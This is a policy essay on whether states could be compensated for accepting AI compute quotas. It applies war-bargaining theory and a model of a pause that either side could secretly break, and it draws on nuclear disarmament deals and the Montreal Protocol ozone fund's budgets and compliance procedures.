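To claim compensation for a military loss, a state would have to explain what its forces would have done with the chips. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why it might not want to. States sometimes exaggerate their strength to get a better bargain, and sometimes hide it because an enemy who knows their plans can counter them. Just before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once.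 Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't use that knowledge to bargain. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by revealing its plans.

A government claiming compensation for lost military compute would be in much the same position. To prove that 15,000 accelerators would have improved its air defences, it would have to describe those defences, possibly to a committee that included its rivals. Without that description, the committee would have to rely on the word of a government that would gain by overstating its loss.

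Even with full disclosure, the military loss would depend on how much compute other states have, whereas a hospital gets the same use from a rented chip however many chips other hospitals rent. Suppose that military power is proportional to compute, and that state A would have 45,000 accelerators and its rival B 55,000, but A accepts a quota of 29,600.

| What B does | A's share of their combined power | A's loss |
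|---|---|---|
| Cuts to 36,200, in the same proportion as A | 45% | None |
| Stays at 55,000 | 35% | 10 points |
| Doubles to 110,000 | 21% | 24 points |

A gives up 15,400 accelerators in every row, but the military value of that loss depends on what other states do. Although real armies depend on much more than chips, the same is true of any measure of relative strength, so a fund can't set a military price per accelerator-year without knowing what everyone else will do.

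### Dividing a prize by relative power

Theorists of war often describe two states as dividing a prize, V, such as disputed territory or control of a shipping route. The states don't have to fight over it, because each knows roughly what it could win by fighting and won't settle for much less. In the middle row of the table, A would get 0.45V without the quota and 0.35V with it, while B's share would rise from 0.55V to 0.65V.

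If B compensates A by handing over the 0.10V it has gained, A ends up with 0.45V and B with 0.55V, which is what they had before. Neither has a reason to sign, and if inspections cost anything, both would rather not. Donors who pay for a fridge factory to change its gas get a healthier ozone layer, whereas B would be buying power from A at exactly what it is worth to both of them.

A deal needs some further gain. Stopping the race might save each state 0.04V in spending, or it might reduce the risk of catastrophe. For the second case, suppose that racing carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole prize, and that the treaty lowers this to 4 percent. The table gives the smallest payment A would accept and the largest B would make, with the money paid at signing.

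| Further gain from the treaty | A's minimum | B's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10V | 0.10V |
| Each state saves 0.04V in race costs | 0.06V | 0.14V |
| The risk of catastrophe falls from 10 to 4 percent | 0.069V | 0.129V |
| Both | 0.029V | 0.169V |

In the last row, any payment between 0.029V and 0.169V leaves both states better off. The ozone fund's rules would deduct A's savings on the race from the payment, but not the value to A of the danger it avoids, which gives 0.06V. Both states could accept that, but they could equally accept 0.04V or 0.15V. They would settle the final figure by bargaining, and A would have an incentive to hide the lowest payment it would accept.

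Nobody knows V in dollars either. If V is $500 billion, 0.10V is $50 billion, and if V is $5 trillion, 0.10V is $500 billion. I can't think of a way to audit how much a shipping route is worth to a government that might go to war over it.

A state could also spend its payment on weapons. Suppose B pays A the 0.10V, and A spends 0.04V of it on missiles and drones that win back five points of relative power. A now has 0.40V plus the remaining 0.06V, or 0.46V. B has 0.60V less the 0.10V it paid, or 0.50V. B would have done better to refuse the treaty unless it also gained from a cheaper or safer race. An ozone grant carries less of this risk because it pays for things like gas detectors and storage tanks. Donors to a compute fund could give fuel or medicine instead of cash, though a government that gets free fuel can spend its fuel budget on missiles.

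### Whether the payments would continue

Suppose A signs in return for annual payments from B. Ten years later, A's chips are obsolete, its engineers have left, and B is far ahead. B might then question whether to keep paying.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's account, two states that understand each other perfectly and prefer a deal to war can still fail to reach a deal, because nobody can force them to keep it. A declining state may attack a rising one, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other state is stronger.

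Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several apparently different causes of war work this way. A state that is weak now but growing has to buy off a rival that is strong now, and it may need to promise payments over many years. Once it has grown, it can get away with paying less. The rival sees this coming and uses its strength while it still has it. If both states care almost as much about the future as the present, bargaining fails when:

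*Δ × (1 − d) > d*

Here Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rival will fight only if the rise is more than 25 percentage points. A rise of ten points is enough only if a war would destroy less than about 9 percent of the prize.

A is in a better position than Powell's declining state, because it can prevent its own decline by refusing to sign. Suppose the prize is worth the same amount every year. Over ten years, A gets 4.5 years' worth of the prize by refusing. It gets the same by signing if B pays it 10% of each year's prize, but only 3.8 years' worth if B stops paying after the third year. So A needs either a promise of larger payments or the money in advance. Paying in advance shifts the risk to B, because A can keep the money and start buying chips again.

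The problem gets worse if the quota tightens every year, as it might have to when algorithms improve. Each cut would require another concession from a state that the last one had weakened. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models states bargaining over things like territory that also make them stronger. If small transfers always change the odds of winning only a little, the two sides never fight. Instead, the stronger side takes a little at a time, which is known as "salami tactics". If extra territory adds little to military strength, the transfers stop at a stable division, but if it adds a lot, the weaker state can lose nearly everything.

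In that model, war becomes possible when a small transfer causes a jump in strength, as handing over a mountain pass might. Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if war is costly. A treaty can reduce a chip quota in arbitrarily small steps, but military usefulness might still jump, for example if only clusters above a certain size could train a model capable of breaking into a rival's command systems. A state whose largest cluster was just above that size would have good reason to worry about the next cut.

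Fearon mentions a remedy from European diplomacy called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This gave the rivals less reason to attack while they still could. The equivalent for compute would be for B to lower its own quota as well as, or instead of, paying A. A quota cut would be harder for B to reverse than a payment, because B could cancel a bank transfer in an afternoon but would need months to replace its chips.

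### A pause that gets harder to keep

Gan's November 2026 model estimates how long two rivals would keep to a pause that either could secretly break. In it, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop trying to build stronger AI models but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips double every six months.

The follower normally makes about four fifths of its progress by picking up what the leader has discovered, and the rest through its own research. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the cheating and restart.

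The leader's time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats. A secret programme that begins in the second year has the same amount of research to do as one that begins in the first, but many more chips to do it with. In the model, four times the compute doubles the speed of research. The time to respond falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two.

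To see whether the countries would keep to the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a score. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't found out in time, and if it is, it ends up racing and gets 1.0. On those scores, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being found out in time reaches 32 percent. If the leader has half as long to respond, inspectors have to find cheating twice as fast, which costs twice as much in the model. Neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. The cost reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the leader's time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months.

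| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | The pause can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
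| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The pause can't start |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable. The model stops applying at 31.8 because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and after that point the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. The row with the 60 percent share is closest to the example with V. A country that expects a small share of control has less to gain from pausing, so it is more tempted to cheat.

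These dates aren't forecasts, since Gan says no evidence guides the values behind the scores. When he replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones in his own simulation, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart it, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might take home. The shrinking response time is a more robust result, since it follows from letting chips accumulate while everything else stays the same.

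Gan's game contains no payments between the countries, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.15, a tenth of what each gains from the pause.

| Payment from leader to follower | Response time needed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 0.15 at signing | 7.7 months | About 16 |
| 0.15 afterwards, only if both have complied | 5.8 months | About 24 |

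Paying the follower a fixed sum at signing shortens the agreement. The follower keeps the money whether or not it cheats, so it is as tempted as before, and the leader has less left to spend on inspectors. If the leader pays the same sum later and only for compliance, as the ozone fund does with its instalments, the follower has something to lose. But a state that worries about being abandoned will want its money at signing. A larger payment doesn't solve this either. If the payment is above about 0.24, the leader gains so little from the pause that the inspection needed to stop the leader from cheating costs more than the leader is willing to pay.

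A flat yearly payment also fits badly, because in this example the follower needs no payment to comply in the first 18 months but needs 0.15 by month 24. The ozone fund's donors agree on its budget every three years, and under Gan's main assumptions the whole pause would fail about halfway through the first budget period.

A better argument for a compute quota is that Gan's pause restricts research but lets chips accumulate, which shortens the response time. A quota that actually froze both countries' compute would keep the leader's response time at 12 months or more, above the 6.9 months it needs. Secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten that time, but paying for the quota might be cheaper than paying for ever faster inspections.

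### What states have accepted for giving up weapons

Governments have paid other governments to give up military assets, most famously after the Soviet Union collapsed. If those prices reflected the assets' strategic value, they could guide a compute fund.

The biggest deal was Megatons to Megawatts. In February 1993, Russia agreed to turn 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from nuclear warheads into fuel for American power stations over 20 years, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). The price was based on the fuel market. *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, attributes about two thirds of the value to enrichment, the work of concentrating the uranium, and one third to the natural uranium. The expected total was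 $12 billion, and the two sides could adjust the price for inflation and market conditions. Sales to power companies were meant to cover the cost, so that the deal would, "with luck", be "budget neutral" for the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*.

The American energy secretary put Russia's eventual earnings at about $17 billion (The Moscow Times, 2013), while Tenex, the Russian seller, estimated some $13 billion (World Nuclear News, *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*). World Nuclear News equates the uranium with 20,000 warheads, so Russia got $650,000 to $850,000 for each. A warhead must be worth more than that to a country that relies on it to prevent an invasion, but Russia was selling material from warheads it was dismantling anyway, and it kept thousands of others.

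Russia also behaved like a company selling fuel. GAO counted five delays by late 2000 in deliveries of the fuel made from warheads. Three happened because Russia couldn't sell its share of the natural uranium, partly because of American and European import restrictions and partly because the market price had fallen below the minimum it would accept. Russia stopped deliveries until it could expect more money.

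The Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991 with an initial $400 million, paid to dismantle the former Soviet arsenal. This closely resembles the ozone fund's method of paying incremental costs, because the programme covered expenses the owner wouldn't otherwise have had, such as explosives to destroy a missile silo.

Ukraine's settlement is the most revealing of the three because Ukraine gave up all the nuclear weapons on its territory. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2016) describes what Ukraine's government wanted and what the United States and Russia agreed to in January 1994.

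| What Ukraine wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| The value of the uranium in its long-range warheads | Reactor fuel from Russia with an equivalent amount of uranium, less processing costs |
| The value of the uranium in short-range warheads it had already sent to Russia | A private Russian promise of compensation, expected to take the form of cancelled energy debt |
| The cost of dismantling missiles, bombers and silos | At least $175 million from Nunn–Lugar |
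| Protection once the weapons were gone | Assurances from the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom |

The first two rows are scrap value, and the third is the cost of disposal. The United States also advanced Russia $60 million to get the fuel moving, but that was an early payment for uranium it was already buying. The last row covers whatever strategic value the weapons had, and it has no dollar figure. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States gave to NATO allies. The assurances mostly repeated promises already made elsewhere.

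Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. According to ExchangeMonitor, the former American official Robert Einhorn thinks countries will now be less likely to accept weak assurances in place of nuclear weapons. This is the commitment problem again, because Ukraine became weaker in return for promises that did not protect it when Russia attacked.

Ukraine's nuclear weapons may have been worth less to it than they appeared. Soon after independence, its officers and officials spent a day discussing what it would take to keep them. The warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years, the country had no test site, and its own nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. According to statements from both capitals, Ukraine couldn't launch the missiles without Russia. Some people in Kyiv thought that other countries would never let Ukraine keep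 the weapons and remain independent. On that view, the weapons had little or even negative value to Ukraine. Pifer suggests that the government may have kept quiet about the review because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position. A donor who had seen the review might have offered less.

Ukraine raised the price by holding out. In August 1993, Russia refused to give Ukraine fuel as compensation for the short-range warheads, which Russia already had. Five months later it agreed to compensate Ukraine for them, but only in a private letter, because it feared similar demands from other former Soviet republics. So the settlement paid for Ukraine's ability to cause trouble, as well as for scrap and disposal. A compute fund that paid one state generously for lost military options would also risk similar demands from others.

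If a fund copied these deals, it would pay a state the resale value of its surplus chips and the cost of removing them. In an earlier example, 8,000 two-year-old H100s had a resale value of $124 million. The state would get nothing for chips it hadn't bought, just as Ukraine got nothing for the new nuclear force it could have built. Promises would have to cover the rest of its military loss, and a government that has seen what happened to Ukraine may not trust them.

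### When equal limits cost little security

All of this assumes that the treaty changes the balance of power, which it may not have to do. In Gan's game, each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development. Each keeps the share of control it would have had in a race, so there is no military loss to pay for. The first row of the table with A and B gives the same result, because A loses nothing when B cuts in proportion.

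I find this persuasive for two leading powers, provided that they agree on what "equal" means. If A and B both had to stop at 30,000 accelerators, they would be level, and B would have lost 0.05V to A. The gap between the United States and China is much larger. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about 88 percent of the two countries' combined compute, and an identical quota would reduce its share to 50 percent. The United States would then have the claim for lost military options, and China ought to pay. Proportional cuts avoid this, but China would have to accept its present position for as long as the treaty lasts.

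Compute quotas are harder on a state that was counting on AI to make up for a small army. Such a state could keep its old share of the world's compute and still be less safe, because the quota doesn't limit its neighbour's tanks.

How much any of these states loses depends on how quickly it can leave the agreement. Finke recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months. A state that left would be weaker until it had rebuilt, and would need to survive that period, but it would not have given up its military position permanently. A fund could reasonably treat the loss as a delay of a year or two, which is still hard to price but much smaller than V.

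## Whether donors would pay

In the earlier example, one state's forgone compute had a rental value of about $19 billion over three years. The Multilateral Fund has approved $4.38 billion for 144 countries since 1991, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and has paid for more than 10,000 projects. A compute fund would have to raise over four times that amount for the one state in the example.

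### How the ozone fund raises its money

The parties that don't qualify for Article 5, mostly developed countries, pay for the fund. Their shares come from the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget mainly by the size of each country's economy. The fund's 49 contributors pay only about 65 percent of the UN's budget, and China, India, Brazil and other developing countries pay most of the rest, so the fund raises its contributors' shares to total 100 percent.

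It also limits every country to 22 percent. The United States already pays 22 percent at the UN, so its share doesn't change, and the other 48 countries have to pay about 1.8 times their UN shares. *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026), from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, puts Japan's share for 2027–2029 at 12.6 percent, Germany's at 10.4 and the United Kingdom's at 7.3. On $360 million of new money, the United States owes about $79 million over the three years, Japan $45 million and Germany $37 million.

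Most donors can pay in their own currency at a rate fixed in advance, so the fund gets less if that currency falls against the dollar. Donors can also spend up to a fifth of their contribution through their own aid agencies, on projects that the Executive Committee approves. Some, such as Germany, have paid with promissory notes, which are written promises that the fund's treasurer can cash later. Notes might suit a compute fund that released its money in tranches, because a recipient state would know that the treasurer already held a donor's signed promise for next year.

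Before each replenishment, the parties ask the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel how much developing countries will need. For factories, the 2026 calculation is roughly:

*need = kilograms to cut × cost per kilogram × 0.85*

The factor of 0.85 removes 15 percent for foreign owners. The panel then adds other items, including repair work, instalments already promised to countries, and $129 million for standing costs such as national ozone offices and agency staff.

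The timing of payments is partly a matter of choice. The panel estimated the cost of HFC cuts from 2027 to 2035 and spread the total over three budget periods in two ways. The 2027–2029 share is $970 million to $1,053 million under one and $702 million to $781 million under the other.

### Budgets since 1991

The parties started with a cautious budget of $160 million for 1991–1993 and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined, especially China and India. The table combines that first budget with later figures from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and the 2026 decision.

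| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carry-over and interest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–2017, per three-year period | 400–474 | 36–99 | 450–573 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

Carry-over is money from one period that the fund uses in the next. It can include contributions that the fund is still waiting for.

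The $965 million for 2024–2026 was a record, but donors' new contributions rose by only about $50 million. Most of the increase was money carried over from earlier years. Probably more than half of the carried-over money was $246 million due in 2018–2020, which the parties had decided to leave until after 2023.

### The November 2026 decision

The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million in carry-over. The expert panel's latest estimate of need was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers between 41 and 57 percent of the estimate.

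The new contributions are the smallest since the fund's first three years. Donors put in $455 million in 1994–1996. American consumer prices have more than doubled since then, so donors are now giving well under half as much in real terms.

Donors had given their reasons in July at a preparatory meeting in Bangkok (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). Australia and the United States said that the money agreed for 2024–2026 had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand, supported by the United States, complained that overestimates led to large sums being rolled over. The United States also called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". Along with Canada, Japan and the EU, it wanted estimates based on how much of the chemicals countries actually use, rather than the most they are allowed to use.

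They had a point about the method. The panel had counted cuts from each country's baseline, as its instructions required, though many countries use less than that. It had also assumed the 19 developing countries that hadn't ratified the Kigali agreement would do so by 2029, and it told Japan this was optimistic.

The unspent money is weaker evidence that countries need less. The HFC cost guidelines came a third of the way through the last budget period, so countries had little time to prepare projects under them. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, totaling $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the 2024–2026 budget. If the slow start explains much of the carry-over, the fund will have to pay for those projects later, with less money left over. allAfrica reports an estimated need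 of another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032.

Developing countries had asked for more. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in Bangkok, China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the budget to match the panel's estimate, and that Cuba warned that countries using very little HFC already got too little for the first stage of their plans. In Kigali, Rwanda's environment minister called for an "adequate and predictable" replenishment. After the decision, many delegates said the sum didn't reflect what countries would need over the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

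If donors to a compute fund paid the same share of an agreed $19.3 billion claim, the state would get between $7.9 billion and $10.9 billion. A state that freezes its compute loses the use of the chips from the first day, whether or not the donors have paid, whereas a fridge factory can delay its conversion until the grant arrives.

### Contributions that don't arrive

The parties have no practical way to make a donor pay. Russia and other former Soviet states built up much of the fund's early arrears in the 1990s, after their economies collapsed. The missed payments did limited damage because these states' shares were fairly small.

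The United States matters far more, since it still has the largest share. Its delegates argued for a smaller budget in the 2026 negotiations, but Congress has to appropriate the money. If Congress appropriated nothing, the fund would lose $79 million of the $360 million, and no other donor would have to make up the difference. If the claim were $19.3 billion and the United States had the same share, the gap would be $4.2 billion.

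Other environmental funds are also under pressure. Germany and other large donors are cutting their climate funding (Eckstein 2026, *Multilateral climate funds*), and in 2025 Germany missed its commitment of €6 billion a year. The Global Environment Facility, a much broader fund, announced that governments have pledged just over $4.5 billion for its next budget. One state's $19.3 billion compute claim would be more than four times that.

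### How large a compute fund would have to be

The bill for one state depends heavily on the method used to calculate it, and a treaty would cover more than one state. According to Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. That is 3.6 million, 36 times as many as the example state has. The table assumes that all these countries accept the same three-year freeze and that none is rich enough to be excluded.

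| What the fund pays for | One state | All states except the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Rent minus costs, at October 2025 prices | $0.2 billion | $7 billion |
| Rent at $2 an hour, with growth assumed at 25 percent a year | $3.1 billion | $111 billion |
| Rent minus costs, at October 2026 prices | $10.2 billion | $367 billion |
| Rent at $2 an hour, with doubling every year | $19.3 billion | $694 billion |

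Of the figures in the table, the ozone fund's $695 million budget would cover only the top one for one state. The bottom figure for all states is about a thousand times that budget. Excluding rich countries, as the ozone fund does, would greatly reduce the figures for all states, since much of this compute is in places like Europe and Japan.

Donors might prefer the top row, but a state could refuse to sign for it. The rule that gives $200 million at one year's prices gives $10.2 billion at the next year's, so donors who agreed to the rule before they knew the price could face a bill about 50 times as large. They would probably insist on a fixed budget. The fund would then have to pay each state only part of its claim or accept fewer states.

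The AI industry could afford sums that would be very large for an aid budget. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it on AI data centres, and planned to spend far more in 2026. Even at the 2025 rate, they would spend as much as the ozone donors' $360 million in less than eight hours. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $44 billion, which is 63 times the ozone fund's budget for the next three years.

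### Why the ozone bill was small

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that replacement chemicals were cheap. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion in the long run and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. With benefits that large, donors could also pay other countries' costs and still gain far more than they spent.

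The replacements also kept each grant small. The hypothetical fridge factory described earlier gets $660,000 to change its gas and goes on selling fridges. Suppose it makes a profit of $500,000 a year. If the treaty had banned fridges instead of the gas, compensating the owners for ten years of lost profit would have cost the fund $5 million, more than seven times as much. A compute quota is closer to a ban on fridges than to a ban on the gas.

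This argument makes the outcome look easier than it was. Chemical companies had little reason to produce replacements on a large scale until governments restricted the old chemicals, so the treaty helped make substitutes cheap. For compute, the nearest equivalent to these substitutes would be better algorithms, but the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on those.

Ozone grants also created business for some companies in donor countries, which sold the new chemicals and equipment. A compute fund would take business away from donor-country companies. If the doubling state would have bought another 700,000 H100s at $31,000 each, chip companies would lose $21.7 billion in sales, more than the donors would be paying the state. Nvidia and its suppliers would have good reason to lobby against the fund in the countries whose votes the fund needed most.

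### Paying a rival

China has been one of the ozone fund's largest recipients, and American taxpayers have helped pay for its grants. The amounts were small enough to attract little attention. A 22 percent US share of China's $385 million HCFC deal came to no more than $85 million over about 17 years, or about $5 million a year.

When the US Senate approved the Kigali agreement in September 2022, it voted 96–0 for an amendment declaring that China was not a developing country and telling the State Department to seek its removal from the treaty's list. China was still on the list in 2026, when the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel budgeted $23.5 million for the next stage of China's HCFC production plan. Since no senator voted against the amendment, even though the treaty only concerned refrigerants, the Senate seems unlikely to agree to pay China to forgo AI chips.

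A full claim from China would also be very large. Ten percent of the world's chips is about 2 million H100s. If that stock would otherwise have doubled every year, China's claim for a three-year freeze would be $385 billion at $2 per H100-hour, and the United States would owe about $85 billion of it. Export controls would reduce the claim, but Congress would still be voting to pay China for forgoing chips that US law had tried to keep from it.

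Congress has paid a former rival before, through Nunn–Lugar, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Americans could see the missiles being cut up. The 1994 deal with North Korea is less encouraging. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year while North Korea froze its plutonium reactors. The oil typically cost tens of millions of dollars a year, yet Congress was reluctant to pay and deliveries often ran late. A compute freeze would be more like the North Korean deal, because donors would pay every year for something not to happen.

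If the United States and China cut in proportion, they may not need to pay each other. Both could be donors, paying third countries that have less to gain from a pause. American legislators might find it easier to vote for a fund if China also paid into it, although China would have to give up its argument that it should receive money as a developing country.

### Charging the states with the most compute

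China's share of the UN budget is about 20 percent. If a compute fund added China to the ozone fund's contributors and increased their shares in the usual way, China's share would be almost 25 percent, but the ceiling would limit it to 22 percent. The fund could instead charge each country according to its share of the world's AI compute, with no ceiling. The table divides the $19.3 billion for one state in these ways.

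| Who pays | Ozone scale | Ozone scale with China added | By share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.9 billion |
| China | Nothing | $4.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| All others | $15.1 billion | $10.8 billion | $3.5 billion |

The ozone scale would be hard to defend for compute. Japan would owe $2.4 billion and Germany $2 billion to keep another country out of a race in which neither is a leader. Charging by compute would put 72 percent of the cost on the United States, whose companies are building the most powerful systems. The United States would probably refuse, though, and could point out that it was already giving up more compute than anyone else. A higher ceiling, perhaps 40 percent, might be a compromise, but the rest of the money would still have to be raised elsewhere.

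### Charging companies

Governments could also collect the money from the companies that own the chips. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, are a precedent. Companies in member states that each receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute in proportion to the amount they receive. Similarly, the United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals domestically in 1990. The tax raised several hundred million dollars a year in the early 1990s, many times what the country owed the Multilateral Fund.

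If only one state were paid, a levy on chips would be easy to afford. The $19.3 billion comes to $6.4 billion a year, or about $320 for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. That adds less than four cents to an hourly rent of $2. The five American companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute would together pay about $4.6 billion a year. They could pass some of this on to customers, and a freeze abroad might help them by holding back competitors.

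But the levy would have to rise quickly, because the doubling state's yearly claim grows sevenfold between the first year and the third. If the treaty also froze the companies' own chips, the number of chips to tax would not grow, so the rate per chip would have to rise sevenfold, from about $90 to $610.

A levy could not pay for every country at full rent either. Covering all states except the United States and China would take $694 billion, or $231 billion a year, which is more than half of what the four largest spenders invested in 2025. The levy would average about $11,600 per chip a year, two thirds of what a chip earns at $2 an hour, so many owners would do better to switch their chips off.

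Congress would have to pass the levy too, since most of the companies are American. Members might support a tax on a few very rich companies more readily than a payment from general taxation. The companies could object that the treaty had already stopped them from building what they wanted, and that they were now paying foreign governments to accept the same limits. Auctioning permits, as the World Economic Forum proposes, would also raise money from them, but Congress would still have to agree to send the proceeds abroad.

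## Whether payment secured compliance

Donors who raised the money would still have to make sure that recipients kept to their quotas. The ozone fund pays in tranches, which it can withhold, and the treaty has a separate procedure for countries that exceed their limits. Developing countries have met most of their targets under this system, but it's hard to tell how much of that compliance resulted from the payments. Scientists measuring the atmosphere have also twice found far more of a gas than governments' reports could explain.

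### How the fund checks before it pays

Every year, governments tell the Ozone Secretariat how much of each controlled chemical they produced, imported and exported. To stay within its limit, a government licenses producers and importers and divides the permitted amount among them as quotas.

The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* ties payment to limits on China's HCFC use. The fund agreed in principle to pay China $270 million between 2011 and 2015 to reduce that use, plus $19.8 million in fees to the agencies managing the work. China agreed to use no more than 18,865 ODP tonnes in 2013 and 2014, and 16,979 in 2015, 10 percent less. (ODP tonnes weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, with CFC-11 counting as 1.) These limits were about 2 percent tighter than the treaty's own. China had to meet several conditions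 before receiving a tranche.

| Condition | What the agreement required |
|---|---|
| Licences and quotas | The government confirms that it has an enforceable system for HCFC imports, production and exports |
| National limit | China has met the limit in every year for which data are due |
| Check on the national total | An independent body chosen by the World Bank verifies it |
| Check on factories | An independent body checks a random sample of at least 5 percent of the production lines converted that year, covering at least 10 percent of the HCFC use they gave up |
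| Progress | China has spent more than 20 percent of the previous tranche and submitted a plan for the next period |
| Deadline | The papers arrive 8 weeks before the Executive Committee meets, or 12 weeks for requests above $5 million |

The factory sample is small. If a sector converted 40 lines in a year and four of the conversions were fake, a random check of two lines would miss all four 81 percent of the time. The check on the national total relies on production data and official trade records, where an unlicensed factory wouldn't appear.

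If China exceeded its limit, the Executive Committee could deduct $160 for every ODP kilogram of the excess, for each year it lasted. This was about twice the $80 per kilogram the fund was paying ($270 million for a cut of 3,386 ODP tonnes). Exceeding the 2015 limit by 1 percent would have cost China $27 million. If China had made no cut that year, the deduction would have been $302 million, more than the whole grant. However, under the agreement the Committee "may" make the deduction but does not have to, and it can restore funding once the country has caught up.

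The timing of the tranches weakened this threat. The Committee was due to approve $198 million of the $270 million by the end of 2013, before anyone could compare a full year's HCFC use with a limit. The actual cut came in 2015, and the Committee was due to consider the last tranche at the end of that year, before the 2015 figures were available. If China had missed the target, the fund could have tried to recover money the agencies hadn't yet spent, but its main leverage would have been China's desire for further grants. A compute agreement that ended after three years would have no further grants to withhold.

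### What happens to a country that breaks its limit

The treaty's non-compliance procedure applies whether or not a country gets money. When a country's report shows that it has exceeded a limit, the Ozone Secretariat refers the case to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member countries. The Committee asks for an explanation and usually works out a plan with the country for returning to compliance. It then makes a recommendation to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do. The parties can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's privileges under the treaty, including access to the fund and the right to trade in controlled chemicals with other members.

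In practice, the parties respond to noncompliance first with help and patience. When Russia told them in 1995 that it could not meet its CFC deadline, they combined support for closing its factories with restrictions on its exports. More recently, they put off deciding whether Saint Lucia had broken its HFC limit until its 2026 figures are available, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

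This leniency makes sense for a small country that has imported too much refrigerant, because a few more years of excess imports do little damage and the country will probably comply in the end. In a compute treaty, it would suit only breaches that are similarly minor and likely to be corrected, such as a late inventory of chips.

### How many countries met their targets

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Developing countries have also cut HCFCs well ahead of schedule. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the 147 developing countries' combined use was 36 percent below the baseline in 2019, when the treaty required 10 percent, and 51 percent below it in 2020, when the treaty required 35 percent. Their latest total is 64 percent below the baseline. The required cut rose to 67.5 percent in 2025, so they needed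 to reduce their use by roughly another tenth that year.

The record on HFCs is a little weaker. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, which for most developing countries meant not exceeding their baselines in 2024. The Environmental Investigation Agency found 14 countries above their baselines in the latest figures for 122 developing countries, some from 2023. Eleven of those were at least 25 percent over, and two were at more than twice their allowance.

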